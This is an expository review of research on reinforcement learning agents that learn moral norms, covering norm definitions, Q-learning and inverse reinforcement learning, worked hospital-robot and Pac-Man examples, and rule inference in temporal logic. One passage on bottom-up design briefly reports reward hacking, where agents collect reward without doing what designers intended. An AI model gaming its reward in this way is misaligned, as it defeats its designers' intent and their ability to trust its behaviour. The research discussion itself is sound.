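# How reinforcement learning agents learn and apply moral norms

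## Norms, reinforcement learning, and the advantages claimed for combining them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program or robot that chooses actions) learns what to do from rewards and penalties. Machine ethics studies how to get machines to behave in morally acceptable ways. *Computational Approaches to Morality* (Bello and Malle, 2023) and *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) both report that machine ethics relied on formal logic for most of its short history. Researchers wrote moral rules in a formal language and had a program reason from them. More recently, a growing number of researchers have turned to reinforcement learning, hoping that an agent could learn a community's norms from experience and keep adjusting them.

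Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, illustrate the problem with a robot that assists hospital nurses. In a patient's room, the robot should be quiet, but it should answer if the patient asks it something and announce itself if it is delivering medication. As fixed rules, these contradict each other, because the robot cannot answer a question and keep quiet. Nurses handle this easily because they treat "in a patient's room" and "in a patient's room, and the patient has just asked a question" as different situations that call for different behaviour. For the robot to do the same, either someone must write down every variant of the situation beforehand or the robot must learn them.

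### What a norm is

A norm, in the working definition of Malle and colleagues, is an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, on two conditions. Enough members of the community must demand of each other that they follow it, and enough of them must in fact follow it. The definition has five parts:

N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

S is the community, C the context and A the action. D is a deontic operator, which marks the action as required, permitted or forbidden. The subscript f is the operator's force, or how strongly people demand that others perform or avoid the action. Force ranges from −1 for the strongest prohibitions to +1 for the strongest prescriptions, with 0 for actions people merely permit. P is prevalence, the extent to which the community complies. For the quiet rule, S might be the staff, patients and visitors of one hospital, C the patient's room and A keeping quiet,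 with illustrative values of 0.6 for force and 0.8 for prevalence.

How strongly people demand a norm (its force) usually matches how widely they follow it (its prevalence), but *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) points out that the two can differ. When a community's norms change, people sometimes go on demanding a norm strongly even as fewer of them obey it. People may also follow a weak norm almost universally because following it benefits them. If half the visitors on a ward take phone calls at the bedside while everyone still thinks they shouldn't, a robot that judged force by behaviour alone would conclude that phone calls are fine.

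The element of demand also separates norms from preferences and goals. People demand that others queue for coffee, so queuing is a norm, but putting milk in the coffee is only a widespread preference because nobody demands it. The element of context separates norms from values. A norm picks out an action and a setting, whereas a person can serve ideals such as honesty and loyalty through many actions in many settings. Sanctions are not part of the definition. Malle, Bello and Scheutz think it conceivable that a community could uphold a norm without ever punishing anyone.

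What would a machine need in order to handle norms the way people do? There are two lists, with overlapping authors. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, proposed that the human norm system has four properties: people learn norms flexibly even though the norms share a general logical format, they store them in structured form, they activate them according to context, and they keep updating them. The 2019 list by Malle, Bello and Scheutz has six entries:

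- Norms come in several types, at least prescriptions, prohibitions and permissions.
- They are specific to contexts, and features of a context activate them.
- They have a prevalence, about which people hold beliefs that may be wrong.
- People demand compliance in degrees, and English has a graded vocabulary for this, from "suggested" up to "required".
- When every available action breaks some norm, people use those degrees to decide which norm to break.
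- Norms probably form a network, with strong or widely shared norms at the core and weaker ones at the edge.

The last entry is the most speculative. The three admit that researchers know little about how human norm networks are organised.

### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modeled as Markov decision processes. Each consists of a set of states s the agent can be in, a set of actions a it can take, a transition function that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function that assigns a number r to each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

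The agent tries to accumulate as much reward as it can over time. Most formulations discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the quantity to maximise, the discounted return, is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the third step adds 8.1 to the return. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means finding a policy with a high expected return.

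One common route goes through Q-values. Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. An agent that knew all its Q-values would only have to pick the action with the highest one. It doesn't know them at the start, so the method called Q-learning begins with guesses and corrects them after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

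The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The learning rate α is the fraction of this difference by which the agent moves its old estimate toward the better-informed one.

Suppose the hospital robot stands at Ms. Jones's door with her medication. It can announce itself and go in, or go in without a word. Either way it ends up at the bedside, where its best Q-value is 10, because handing over the medication is what it came for. A supervising nurse gives it +1 for announcing itself and −5 for walking in silently. Let α be 0.1 and γ 0.9, and let the current estimates be 2 for announcing and 4 for silence. Now the robot announces itself. The better-informed guess is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, the gap is 10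 − 2 = 8, and the new estimate is 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.8. Two more announcements bring it to 3.52 and then to 4.17, which is above the estimate for silence. (That one stays put, since −5 + 9 is already 4.)

A robot that always took the action with the highest current estimate would never have announced itself, because its estimate was 4 for walking in unannounced and only 2 for announcing itself. To learn, it has to explore, which means trying actions whose value is still uncertain. A simple way to do this is to choose at random on a small share of occasions. If the robot picks randomly between its two actions on one visit in ten, it announces itself on about one visit in twenty, and it takes about sixty visits to collect the three announcements it needs. On the other fifty-seven or so, it walks in on a patient unannounced. Mistakes on this scale help explain why Malle, Bello and Scheutz, who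 think such an agent could learn from the feedback of trustworthy people, did not want it to experiment in social environments.

In the example, the robot's estimate for silent entry is 4, but that number doesn't show whether a norm is involved. A robot with no norms could have the same estimate for an entrance that merely wasted its battery. Malle, Bello and Scheutz make a similar complaint about most learning methods. The agent learns which action is best in the context, but the standard of "best" could be a norm, a desire, a habit or physical convenience. Such an agent can't explain its conduct by pointing to a norm, and it can't notice that two norms conflict.

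### Writing norms down, learning them, or both

Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition, is the main rival tradition and does not have this difficulty. If a robot must announce itself when delivering medication, and it is delivering medication now, a deontic reasoner derives that it must announce itself now. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, lists three advantages: designers can check whether an agent is behaving well by a given set of norms, derive duties that nobody stated explicitly, and add exceptions for unusual cases. The derivation also serves as a justification, whereas Knoks and Slavkovik complain that an agent trained on human feedback can offer no real justification for a decision except that it maximised the reward.

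Logic of this kind usually goes with top-down design, in which people give the agent its norms in advance, whereas in bottom-up design the agent learns them from experience or data. The distinction goes back to work by Wallach and colleagues. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) extends it into a continuum, with hand-coded logical rules at one extreme and methods that infer moral preferences entirely from human behaviour or judgements at the other. The latter include training language models on human feedback.

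Writing down every norm a robot needs would be difficult, as the nurse robot illustrates. Malle and colleagues would start it with a dozen or so broad contexts, such as the hallway, the nurses' break room and the patient's room. Each splits into variants, depending on whether the patient is alone, a doctor is present or a visitor is there. Five such yes-or-no features would turn twelve contexts into 384, and if the robot can perform fifty actions, someone might have to rule on 19,200 pairs of context and action. Most pairs will need no ruling, because most actions are irrelevant in most contexts. The harder problem is that nobody can list the relevant features in advance, and Malle and colleagues expect the robot to meet new variants once it starts work.

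Tennant and colleagues make a similar point about the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot must not harm a human being. "Harm" means such different things in different environments that no one has yet turned the rule into a general constraint for an open-ended robot. They add that written rules miss preferences people hold but can't state, and that rules that seem fine individually can contradict each other in a complicated situation. In one of Asimov's stories, a robot gets stuck between two of its laws and stops moving, which puts its human colleagues in danger. Ranking the rules would break such a deadlock, but people disagree about how to rank them.

 

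These objections apply mainly to a fixed and complete rule book. A designer who works in logic can add rules later, as legislators do, but someone has to notice the gap and write the rule.

Bottom-up design also has problems. Alcaraz objects that it doesn't guarantee what the agent has learned, and that designers may be unable to tell whether the agent favours some norms over others or has learned something malicious. Tennant and colleagues add that learning takes a great deal of data, and that agents sometimes collect reward without doing what the designers wanted, which is known as reward hacking. Prohibitions are also hard to learn by observation, because people who obey them typically do nothing that an onlooker could see.

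This has led to interest in hybrids, which start from explicit norms and learn the rest. Malle, Bello and Scheutz called this the safest and most effective approach for the foreseeable future. In the version of Malle and colleagues, researchers ask members of the community which norms apply where and store the answers in a starting norm base, which people then correct in a norm-learning game. In Alcaraz's version, a symbolic reasoner determines whether a norm applies, and a reinforcement learner learns how to act. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) concede in *Computational Machine Ethics* that readers may disagree about whether an approach is bottom-up or hybrid.

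### The four claims

Between them, these researchers credit reinforcement learning, or hybrids built on it, with four advantages for moral decision making:

1. An agent can learn norms that nobody wrote down for it, by observing people and by exploring.
2. It can revise the rules it was given.
3. It can apply different norms in different situations.
4. It can represent how strongly a norm binds, and so break a weak norm to keep a strong one.

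Malle and colleagues are the main source for the claimed advantages. They note that reinforcement learners can discover rewards they did not know in advance. Their design adds feedback that changes the norm base, a separate decision process for each context, and a force attached to every norm. Tennant and colleagues support the claims about learning and revision. They list among the strengths of bottom-up methods that agents can acquire implicit preferences and keep adapting as preferences change. Malle, Bello and Scheutz are more guarded about context and force, writing that algorithms which infer rewards from observed behaviour can capture patterns in specific contexts and "may be able to code for degrees of norm demand".

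Malle and colleagues have reservations about plain reinforcement learning. They call a robot that follows a strict Markov decision process "the ultimate rationally selfish agent", because the value of each action comes entirely from the reward for the change it brings about. Polite and blunt delivery both get information across, yet people value the polite version more. They also warn that an ordinary reward function does not distinguish one person's preferences from a community norm. They propose adding explicit norms to the decision process, but wrote in 2020 that the resulting model had yet to be fully tested.

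The claimed advantages therefore need to be separated from the comparison with logic. Conditional obligations are standard in deontic logic, and there are also proposals for logics of graded normativity, so context and force are not unique to reinforcement learning. Its distinctive potential advantage is that an agent could learn both. Prevalence is part of the definition of a norm, but none of the four advantages corresponds to it.

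Morris and Cushman (2018) use the reinforcement learning framework to describe competing explanations of why people comply with norms, which gives moral psychologists a precise way to tell the explanations apart. Research on people and research on machines could plausibly share this framework, though describing human compliance well doesn't show that a given robot will comply.

For *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) searched seven databases for work published before January 2024. They found 605 results and kept 62 papers according to their text, or 48 according to a figure caption. The number of papers rose steadily from 2020 and peaked in 2023. Most of the test settings were small, such as grid worlds with forbidden squares, foraging games in which agents share or steal food, and a version of Pac-Man in which eating the ghosts counts as unethical.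 Only two papers used what the reviewers call moderately sophisticated simulations, one of smart electricity grids and one of financial markets.

Research teams rarely used the same test setting, and they generally compared their ethical agents with agents that had no ethics. Beating such a baseline shows that the added reward or constraint has an effect, but not whether a logical rule book would have done as well. The restriction to small environments has also persisted since the review. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) find that promising approaches to norm-sensitive agents still tend to suit environments with modest numbers of states, and they have begun to adapt one such approach to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network replaces the table of Q-values.

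## Inferring a reward function from observed behaviour

In the Q-learning example, the hospital robot learned to announce itself only after walking in on about fifty-seven patients unannounced. It could avoid most of these intrusions by watching nurses first. Nurses don't give out numerical rewards, so the robot would have to infer the rewards that would explain what they do. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. It starts from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions from someone the designers assume follows the norms.

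### How the inference works

Designers usually assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + …

A feature φ is something measurable about a step, such as whether the robot announced itself. Its weight w is how much the feature counts for or against the action. The designer chooses the features, and the algorithm infers the weights.

The algorithm also needs a model of how demonstrators choose. People don't always take the best action, so the usual model only makes better actions more likely, with the probability rising exponentially with the Q-value:

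P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b))

The sum is over the actions b available in state s. β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. At 0 the choice is random, and at very high values the best action is nearly certain. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) and *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) still use this model. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the recorded demonstrations as probable as possible.

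Suppose the robot watches ten deliveries of medication, and the nurses announce themselves in nine. The reward has one feature, with weight w, which is 1 for announcing and 0 for silence, and β is 1. As before, both actions lead to the bedside, which is worth 9 after discounting. The Q-values are therefore w + 9 for announcing and 9 for silence. The 9s cancel, and the probability of announcing is eʷ / (eʷ + 1).

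| Weight w | Probability of announcing | Probability of the ten observed deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.001 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.016 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.039 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.031 |

The best weight is 2.2. A higher weight would make the one silent entry too improbable. The algorithm doesn't have to try every value to find it. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how travellers choose routes and activities, explains that an algorithm can work out which way to adjust a weight by comparing how often a feature occurs in the demonstrations with how often it would occur under the current weights. At w = 0 the nurses announce themselves nine times and the model predicts five, so the weight goes up. At 2.2 the model also predicts nine. In longer tasks, every change to the weights also changes the Q-values, so many algorithms have to solve a new reinforcement learning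 problem after each adjustment.

The 2.2 is the logarithm of the odds, nine to one. If the nurses announced themselves 99 times in 100, the weight would be 4.6, and if they did so half the time, it would be 0. So the weight reflects how common the behaviour is, not how much force the norm has. On the ward where half the visitors take phone calls, the inferred weight on staying off the phone is zero. Observation reveals a little more when following the norm has a known disadvantage. If announcing themselves caused the nurses a delay with a reward of −1, the same nine in ten would imply a weight of 3.2.

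### Pac-Man and the ghosts

*Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2019) describes an early application to norms, using a version of Pac-Man. Pac-Man collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Certain capsules make the ghosts "scared" for a while, and he can then eat the ghosts for 200 points each. The agent was not given the norm that Pac-Man shouldn't eat ghosts and had to learn it from 100 demonstrations.

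Noothigattu and colleagues would have preferred human demonstrators but used a program instead. They trained it with an extra penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost, then had it move at random 3% of the time to imitate human error. Their fitting method compares average feature counts and does not use the exponential model. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) describes the method at greater length. As a check, they also applied the method to a program that played only for points. The inferred weights below are in thousandths.

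| Event | Reward in the game | Inferred from playing for points | Inferred from sparing ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | +10 | +2.44 | +2.84 |
| Winning | +500 | +138.80 | +55.07 |
| Eating a ghost | +200 | +282.49 | −970.59 |
| Losing | −500 | −949.17 | −234.34 |

(The summary by Knoks and Slavkovik lists the events in an order that doesn't match the weights, and misprints the weight for winning as 0.5507 instead of 0.05507.)

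An agent trained on the last column ate 0.03 ghosts per game. It averaged 1,269 points, and the maximum without eating ghosts was 1,370. An agent trained on the game's own rewards averaged 1,676 out of a possible 2,170.

Noothigattu and colleagues didn't want to rely on the ghost-sparing policy alone, because people who are good at showing what not to do may be poor at scoring points. They added a second learner, the orchestrator, which chooses at every step between that policy and one that plays for points, based only on the distance to the nearest edible ghost. Its reward gives weight λ to the inferred reward and 1 − λ to the game's reward. Pac-Man ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or less and almost none when it was above 0.22. At moderate values above 0.22, anyone watching could tell which policy was in use, because the orchestrator played for points until a capsule made the ghosts edible,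 switched to the ghost-sparing policy until the effect wore off, and then switched back.

This partly answers the complaint that prohibitions are hard to learn by observation. The demonstrator kept passing up 200 points, which an algorithm can detect if it is given the right features. This one was given exactly the four events in the table, including "ghosts eaten", so it only had to find a number for that feature. The designers of a nurse robot would have to think of "announced itself" before the robot could learn that it matters. The user also has to choose λ. The last column mixes the goals of the game with the penalty for eating ghosts, which is why Knoks and Slavkovik deny that it is a moral reward.

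### Ordinary behaviour as the standard

Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that recordings of people going about their ordinary business are much easier to collect than demonstrations of the exact task. They assume that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever goal people are pursuing, so they do not infer a full reward function.

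Ethics shaping estimates how likely people are to take each action in each state and compares this with the agent's own probabilities. It penalises actions that people hardly ever take but the agent is more likely to take, and rewards actions that people nearly always take but the agent is less likely to take. The designer sets the thresholds for "hardly ever" and "nearly always". The size of the adjustment is a constant times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If nurses announce themselves 95% of the time when entering a room and a robot does so 20% of the time, the divergence is 1.9. With a constant of 1, entering silently lowers the robot's reward by 1.9 and announcing itself raises it by 1.9. The adjustment shrinks to zero as the robot's behaviour approaches the nurses'.

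In one of three simulations, a robot crosses a room to fetch milk. The task reward is 20 for the milk and −1 for every step, which gives the robot no reason to steer around the sixteen babies on the floor, five of them crying. The simulated people moved at random, except that they avoided quiet babies and comforted crying ones beside them with a probability of 0.95. With ethics shaping, the robot learned both behaviours, and it comforted more babies than the simulated people did because it planned its route. In two driving simulations, an agent with ethics shaping hit far fewer injured cats and picked up more stranded elderly people than an ordinary learner, and had about as many collisions.

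Wu and Lin programmed their simulated people to behave well, so the experiments don't test the assumption that real people usually do. The method depends heavily on that assumption because ethics shaping treats rare actions as wrong and common ones as right. If nurses hardly ever sing, a robot that sings to a frightened child gets a penalty. If nearly all visitors take phone calls at the bedside, the robot gets a bonus for doing the same.

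### Demonstrators who disagree

Both methods pool their demonstrators. Noothigattu and colleagues expected real demonstrations to come from users with different versions of good behaviour. *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) instead infers a separate reward function for each demonstrator, using neural networks rather than hand-picked features. It then combines these functions in a weighted sum. An expert determines the weights by comparing pairs of the agent's runs and saying which is better. The program chooses the pairs that should rule out the most candidate weights.

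In one test, one simulated demonstrator helped people and another cleaned dirty tiles. Both avoided stepping on vases. The agent also earned a reward for delivering packages. Peschl and colleagues tried many target mixes of the three jobs, using 25 comparisons for each, and found that most of the policies came close to the target. The more the agent focused on deliveries, the more vases it broke, because breaking them did not affect the delivery reward.

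They then removed the delivery reward and tried to sabotage the agent with 25 comparisons that always favoured the run with more broken vases. The agent still broke fewer and fewer vases as it trained. Both inferred rewards penalised breaking vases, and their weights could not be negative, so no combination could favour it. This is useful for learning norms because it protects whatever the demonstrators agree on, but it would also protect a bad habit they share.

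MORAL also needed little feedback. In a simulated fire with six people to rescue, the agent learned from 50 demonstrations, 25 comparisons and a reward for fighting the fire. It rescued 5.8 people on average and spent 40 of its 75 steps at the extinguisher. A rival method that learned only from comparisons, 1,000 of them, rescued 5.6 people and spent 12 steps at the extinguisher. However, all the feedback was simulated, and the agent matched the target mixes much less closely when Peschl and colleagues made a tenth of the answers random. One expert also decides the final mix, and they accept that a technical method cannot settle which values an agent ought to have.

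In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) had agents infer reward functions from the behaviour of 300 American participants in a cooking game. One player has a shorter walk to the onions than the other. That player can pass onions across, but doing so lowers their own score. In the first round, participants who identified as Latino shared 0.24 onions per soup, and those who identified as White shared 0.14. The reward functions inferred from the two groups differed in the same direction, and the agents could apply what they had learned to new scenarios.

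*Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing. Each inferred reward is therefore an average over people who differed a great deal. The rewards were also inferred only from how people played, not from whether they would blame someone who kept the onions. They show what each group tended to do in the game, but not whether either group has a norm of sharing.

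### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even with perfect demonstrations, the inference has no unique answer. In the hospital example, the weight was 2.2 because β was 1. If β is 2, a weight of 1.1 fits just as well. Adding 5 to the reward for both actions doesn't change the fit. The problem is worse if the algorithm only requires that the demonstrated behaviour be optimal, with no model of how often people make mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) notes that a reward that is the same for every action then fits any demonstrations, because it makes all behaviour equally good.

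A less obvious ambiguity comes from shifting rewards in time. Suppose each state s has an arbitrary number Φ(s), and each move from s to s′ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the agent's reward. Over a whole run, the discounted additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does, so the best behaviour doesn't change. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), terms of this kind are the only remaining uncertainty about the reward function once the environment, the discount factor γ and the model of how the agent chooses actions are fixed.

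Such adjustments can change what the reward seems to be about. Suppose one robot gets 2.2 for announcing itself, while another gets nothing for the act but 2.44 on the next step if the patient knows that someone has come in. With γ = 0.9, the two rewards differ only by adjustments of this kind, so the robots behave identically as long as announcing always alerts the patient. The first reward resembles a rule about announcing oneself, and the second a wish not to startle people. With a patient who can't hear, the first robot would still announce itself, but the second would have no reason to.

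The Pac-Man table shows how much inferred weights can differ from the actual rewards. In the game, winning is worth two and a half ghosts. In the weights inferred from playing for points, a ghost is worth two wins, yet Noothigattu and colleagues judged that the two sets of numbers led to almost the same best play. The ghost-sparing program had learned from a penalty for eating ghosts that was at most twice the penalty for losing, but in the inferred weights it was about four times the penalty for losing. The method therefore got the direction of the norm right, but the size of the weight was a misleading measure of the norm's strength.

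*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that when the model leaves out part of the situation, the inferred reward can reflect people's beliefs and the constraints they face as well as what they value. If the nurses announce themselves because they have to speak into an intercom to open the door, but the robot's model leaves out the intercom, the robot will infer that they value announcing themselves.

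Behaviour alone also doesn't show whether people demand an action or only prefer it, and this ambiguity, unlike the others, is specific to norms. If nine in ten hospital staff queue for their coffee and nine in ten put milk in it, inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward of 2.2 for both (with the same β and no other costs), although people demand only the queuing. Versions that infer different rewards for different contexts have the same problem, because people's preferences also depend on context. More recordings of the same kind won't help, because they don't show what people demand of each other.

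### Adding other kinds of feedback

Recent work tries to narrow down the reward by combining demonstrations with other feedback. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six types across ten environments and found that types other than comparisons can also produce good models of the reward. Baur and colleagues infer a single reward from four types at once. In their grid worlds, each type left different gaps:

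- Demonstrations fixed the reward along the demonstrator's path and said little about the rest of the grid.
- Comparisons covered more ground but sometimes overrated places that the agent merely passed through often.
- Ratings identified the goal reliably, but gave little detail about its surroundings.
- Stops, in which a supervisor halts the agent, marked out bad regions without showing what to do instead.

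Combining all four types of feedback (demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops) gave the best or nearly the best performance in four of six environments. When Baur and colleagues corrupted the comparisons, the ratings or the stops in two grid worlds, the combined method kept at least 90% of its performance, but when they corrupted the demonstrations, it kept only 38% to 50%. Some of the benefit of combining types came from having more feedback in total. With the total held constant, a single informative type often beat a mixture in the grid worlds.

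The method could perform well without finding the true reward. In one grid world, the agent trained on the combined feedback did as well as an optimal one, but its inferred reward was 0.48 away from the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1 that already ignores differences in scaling, added constants and the timing of rewards. This error hardly matters while the agent stays in that grid world, but it matters a good deal if the agent moves elsewhere.

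Larian and colleagues explain part of the gap. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations ruled out the most candidate rewards, because each demonstration implies that none of the demonstrator's alternatives was better. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out more than demonstrations did. But even unlimited feedback from a single environment leaves some ambiguity. Changing the environment, as in the example of the patient who can't hear, removes more of it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that if the environments differ enough in how actions lead to new states, the inferred reward will carry over to new environments even if it isn't fully determined.

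These methods should help a robot work out whether nurses care about the announcement itself or about not startling patients. They are much less help in distinguishing norms from preferences, because they treat all feedback as evidence about one reward function, whatever the person's reason for giving it. Stops are the closest to a demand, since someone who halts another's action is objecting to it. But in the model of Baur and colleagues, a stop means only that the agent's choices have fallen too far short of the best available. A supervisor might stop a robot for breaking a ward rule or for being slow, and the model would treat both stops the same way.

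## Inferring explicit rules from observed behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning would give the hospital robot a number, such as 2.2 for announcing itself. Other methods infer a rule that people can read, such as "announce yourself before you enter a patient's room". Staff could correct this rule or add it to the robot's norm base, and the robot could check a planned action against it.

### Rules that depend on the past

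A rule can also refer to earlier events. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) describes a care robot that should give care if and only if the patient wants it. The patient occasionally signals consent or withdraws it, and the latest signal holds until the next one. In the simulation, consent and withdrawal each had a 10% chance at any time step. On the other 80% of steps, the patient gave no signal and the robot had to act on an earlier one.

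An ordinary reward function depends only on the current step. Kasenberg and colleagues gave an inverse reinforcement learner 30 demonstrations by an agent that followed the norm. In each of 500 trials, the learner then did the wrong thing on 30% to 70% of steps, either giving care without consent or neglecting a patient who wanted it. They conclude that such a learner can't capture the norm because the state doesn't include the patient's standing wish.

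The experiment doesn't quite prove this. The state did include whether the robot had given care on the step before, so a robot that obeyed every new signal and otherwise repeated its last action would have followed the norm with no further memory. The learner missed this policy because it could attach rewards only to states, not to actions in a state. The patient's next signal doesn't depend on what the robot does, so such rewards favour the same action in every state. The robot would need more memory if it had to break off and recharge, since its last action would then no longer show what the patient wanted.

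To add the standing wish to the state, designers would have to know in advance which parts of the past will matter, and Kasenberg and colleagues argue that this is virtually the same as knowing the norm. Their argument seems right for a robot that has to learn unfamiliar norms, but less so for a hospital, where everyone knows that consent matters. They also concede that their own method needs to be given a list of basic facts, such as "consent given", from which to build its rules.

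### Searching for rules in temporal logic

They defend the method that Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) present in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*. It expresses norms in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always", "eventually", "at the next step" and "until". In this language the consent norm becomes: always, if the patient consents, the agent gives care until the patient withdraws consent, and if the patient withdraws it, the agent gives none until the patient consents again.

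To compare candidate rules, Kasenberg and Scheutz define a violation cost, the smallest number of time steps one must delete from a record for the rest to obey the rule, with later steps counting for less. Suppose the rule is "always be quiet" and the robot makes a noise at steps 3 and 7. The rest of the record obeys the rule once those two steps are deleted, so with a discount factor of 0.9, the violation cost is 0.9³ + 0.9⁷, or about 1.2.

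A good rule is one that the demonstrators rarely break but an agent acting at random breaks often. A rule that nobody could break explains nothing, because it doesn't distinguish the two. Among rules that explain the behaviour equally well, the method ranks shorter ones higher. It searches for rules by genetic programming, repeatedly recombining and altering the better formulas in a population of 100 over 50 generations.

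In one test, an agent always tried to bring about a good state but succeeded only 1% of the time. The method found the correct rule ("always good") in all 20 runs when it used the agent's actions, but in only 2 of 20 when it used outcomes alone. With outcomes alone, it usually returned a formula that nothing could satisfy.

In the other test, a robot vacuumed a dirty room under the rule "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". The method never recovered this rule. Instead, it returned "the room is always clean" and "the room will always eventually be clean" in every run. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that these describe the behaviour better, since they are simpler and lead to the same actions. But people might care which rule a robot has learned, because a robot whose rule concerns only the state of the room has no reason to vacuum if it can get the room clean some other way. The action-based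 search also took about nine hours in a world with 77 states.

*Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (Scheutz and Little, 2025) describes how Kasenberg and Scheutz next attached a weight to each norm, so that an agent facing a conflict breaks the norms with the smallest total weight. They then developed methods to infer the weights of known norms from demonstrations and to search for a minimal set of norms that, once weighted, reproduces the behaviour as closely as possible. These methods had formal guarantees but were feasible only in small domains.

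### Obligatory until someone does otherwise

Scheutz and Little's own algorithm avoids the search through formulas. The robot watches demonstrators whom it assumes to be following the norms, and it sorts their actions in three steps:

1. When it sees someone take an action in a state, it records that action as obligatory in that state.
2. If anyone later takes a different action in the same state, it reclassifies both actions as permitted.
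3. It treats every action it hasn't seen in that state as forbidden, unless it has instructions or evidence to the contrary.

The robot then learns its task by reinforcement learning. When an action is obligatory, the robot must take it, and when several are permitted, it explores only among those.

Suppose the robot watches a shopper in a supermarket turn north at the entrance and then walk east to the shopping baskets. Every step of this route becomes obligatory. A second shopper turns east at the entrance and then walks north to the same baskets. Because the shoppers acted differently at the entrance, north and east are now both permitted there. Everywhere else on the two routes, the robot has seen only one action, so that action is obligatory. The robot only has to learn whether turning north or east gets it to the baskets faster. It will never try walking into a shelf, because it hasn't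 seen anyone do that.

The robot can also do better than anyone it watched. If one shopper takes a detour on the way to the baskets and another takes one on the way to the checkout, the robot can combine the direct parts of both trips.

Scheutz and Little tested the algorithm in a simulated supermarket with 437 positions. The robot first had to learn to fetch a basket, and received 1,000 demonstrations. There were 349 positions it could reach short of the goal, and in 278 of them (80%) it found a single obligatory action. The comparison with other learners came out as follows:

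| Learner | Speed | Norm violations |
|---|---|---|
| Scheutz and Little's robot | Fetched the basket on nearly every attempt from the start | None |
| Ordinary Q-learning | Needed about 1,500 episodes to fetch it reliably | More than 50 in some early episodes of the full shopping task |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | About 50 hours to infer a reward function for fetching the basket | No count given |

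The comparison somewhat favours the new algorithm because the demonstrations came from a Q-learning agent that had already trained for 2,500 episodes, with a penalty of 50 for every violation. This hardly matters if a hospital has competent nurses for the robot to watch, but if it has to train an artificial demonstrator first, the violations simply happen during that training.

The robot's lack of violations also depends on the simulation. Every demonstrator follows the norms and every action has its intended effect, so a robot that only copies what others have done in the same state has little opportunity to break a norm. It could still break one if the state left out something the norms refer to. For example, suppose a shopper with a full basket turns to the checkout and another with empty hands walks past it. If the state includes only the shopper's position, both actions are permitted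 there, and the robot may walk past the checkout with a full basket.

If actions can misfire, the robot may also land in a state it has never seen anyone enter. Everything it could do there is forbidden, and the algorithm gives it no way to leave. Scheutz and Little suggest that it could try actions until it gets back to a familiar state, or rely on more general rules.

They have a second algorithm for finding such rules. It looks for places that all the demonstrators visited and compares the facts before and after each one. In the experiment, two shoppers had different lists, one with chicken and one with lettuce. Both had no basket when they arrived at the basket stand and both had one when they left. The robot therefore hypothesised that at some point a shopper must have a basket. Further comparisons yielded obligations to put something in it, pay and leave. In temporal logic, with F for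 "eventually" and O for "it is obligatory that", the rule about baskets and payment is

F(O has(agent, basket) ∧ F O paid(agent, shopped items))

This rule requires the shopper to get a basket at some point and later pay for the shopping. Unlike the rules about single positions, it doesn't depend on the route. A robot that had learned the rule could explain that it had to pay before leaving the store, which Scheutz and Little think a reward learner could not do.

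The algorithm found what successful shopping trips have in common, rather than the norms of the store. The simulator monitors twelve norms, and none of them requires anyone to take a basket. The norm closest to the inferred payment rule forbids leaving with unpaid food. A shopper who comes in, finds the chicken sold out and goes home has done nothing wrong, yet has broken three of the four rules that the robot inferred.

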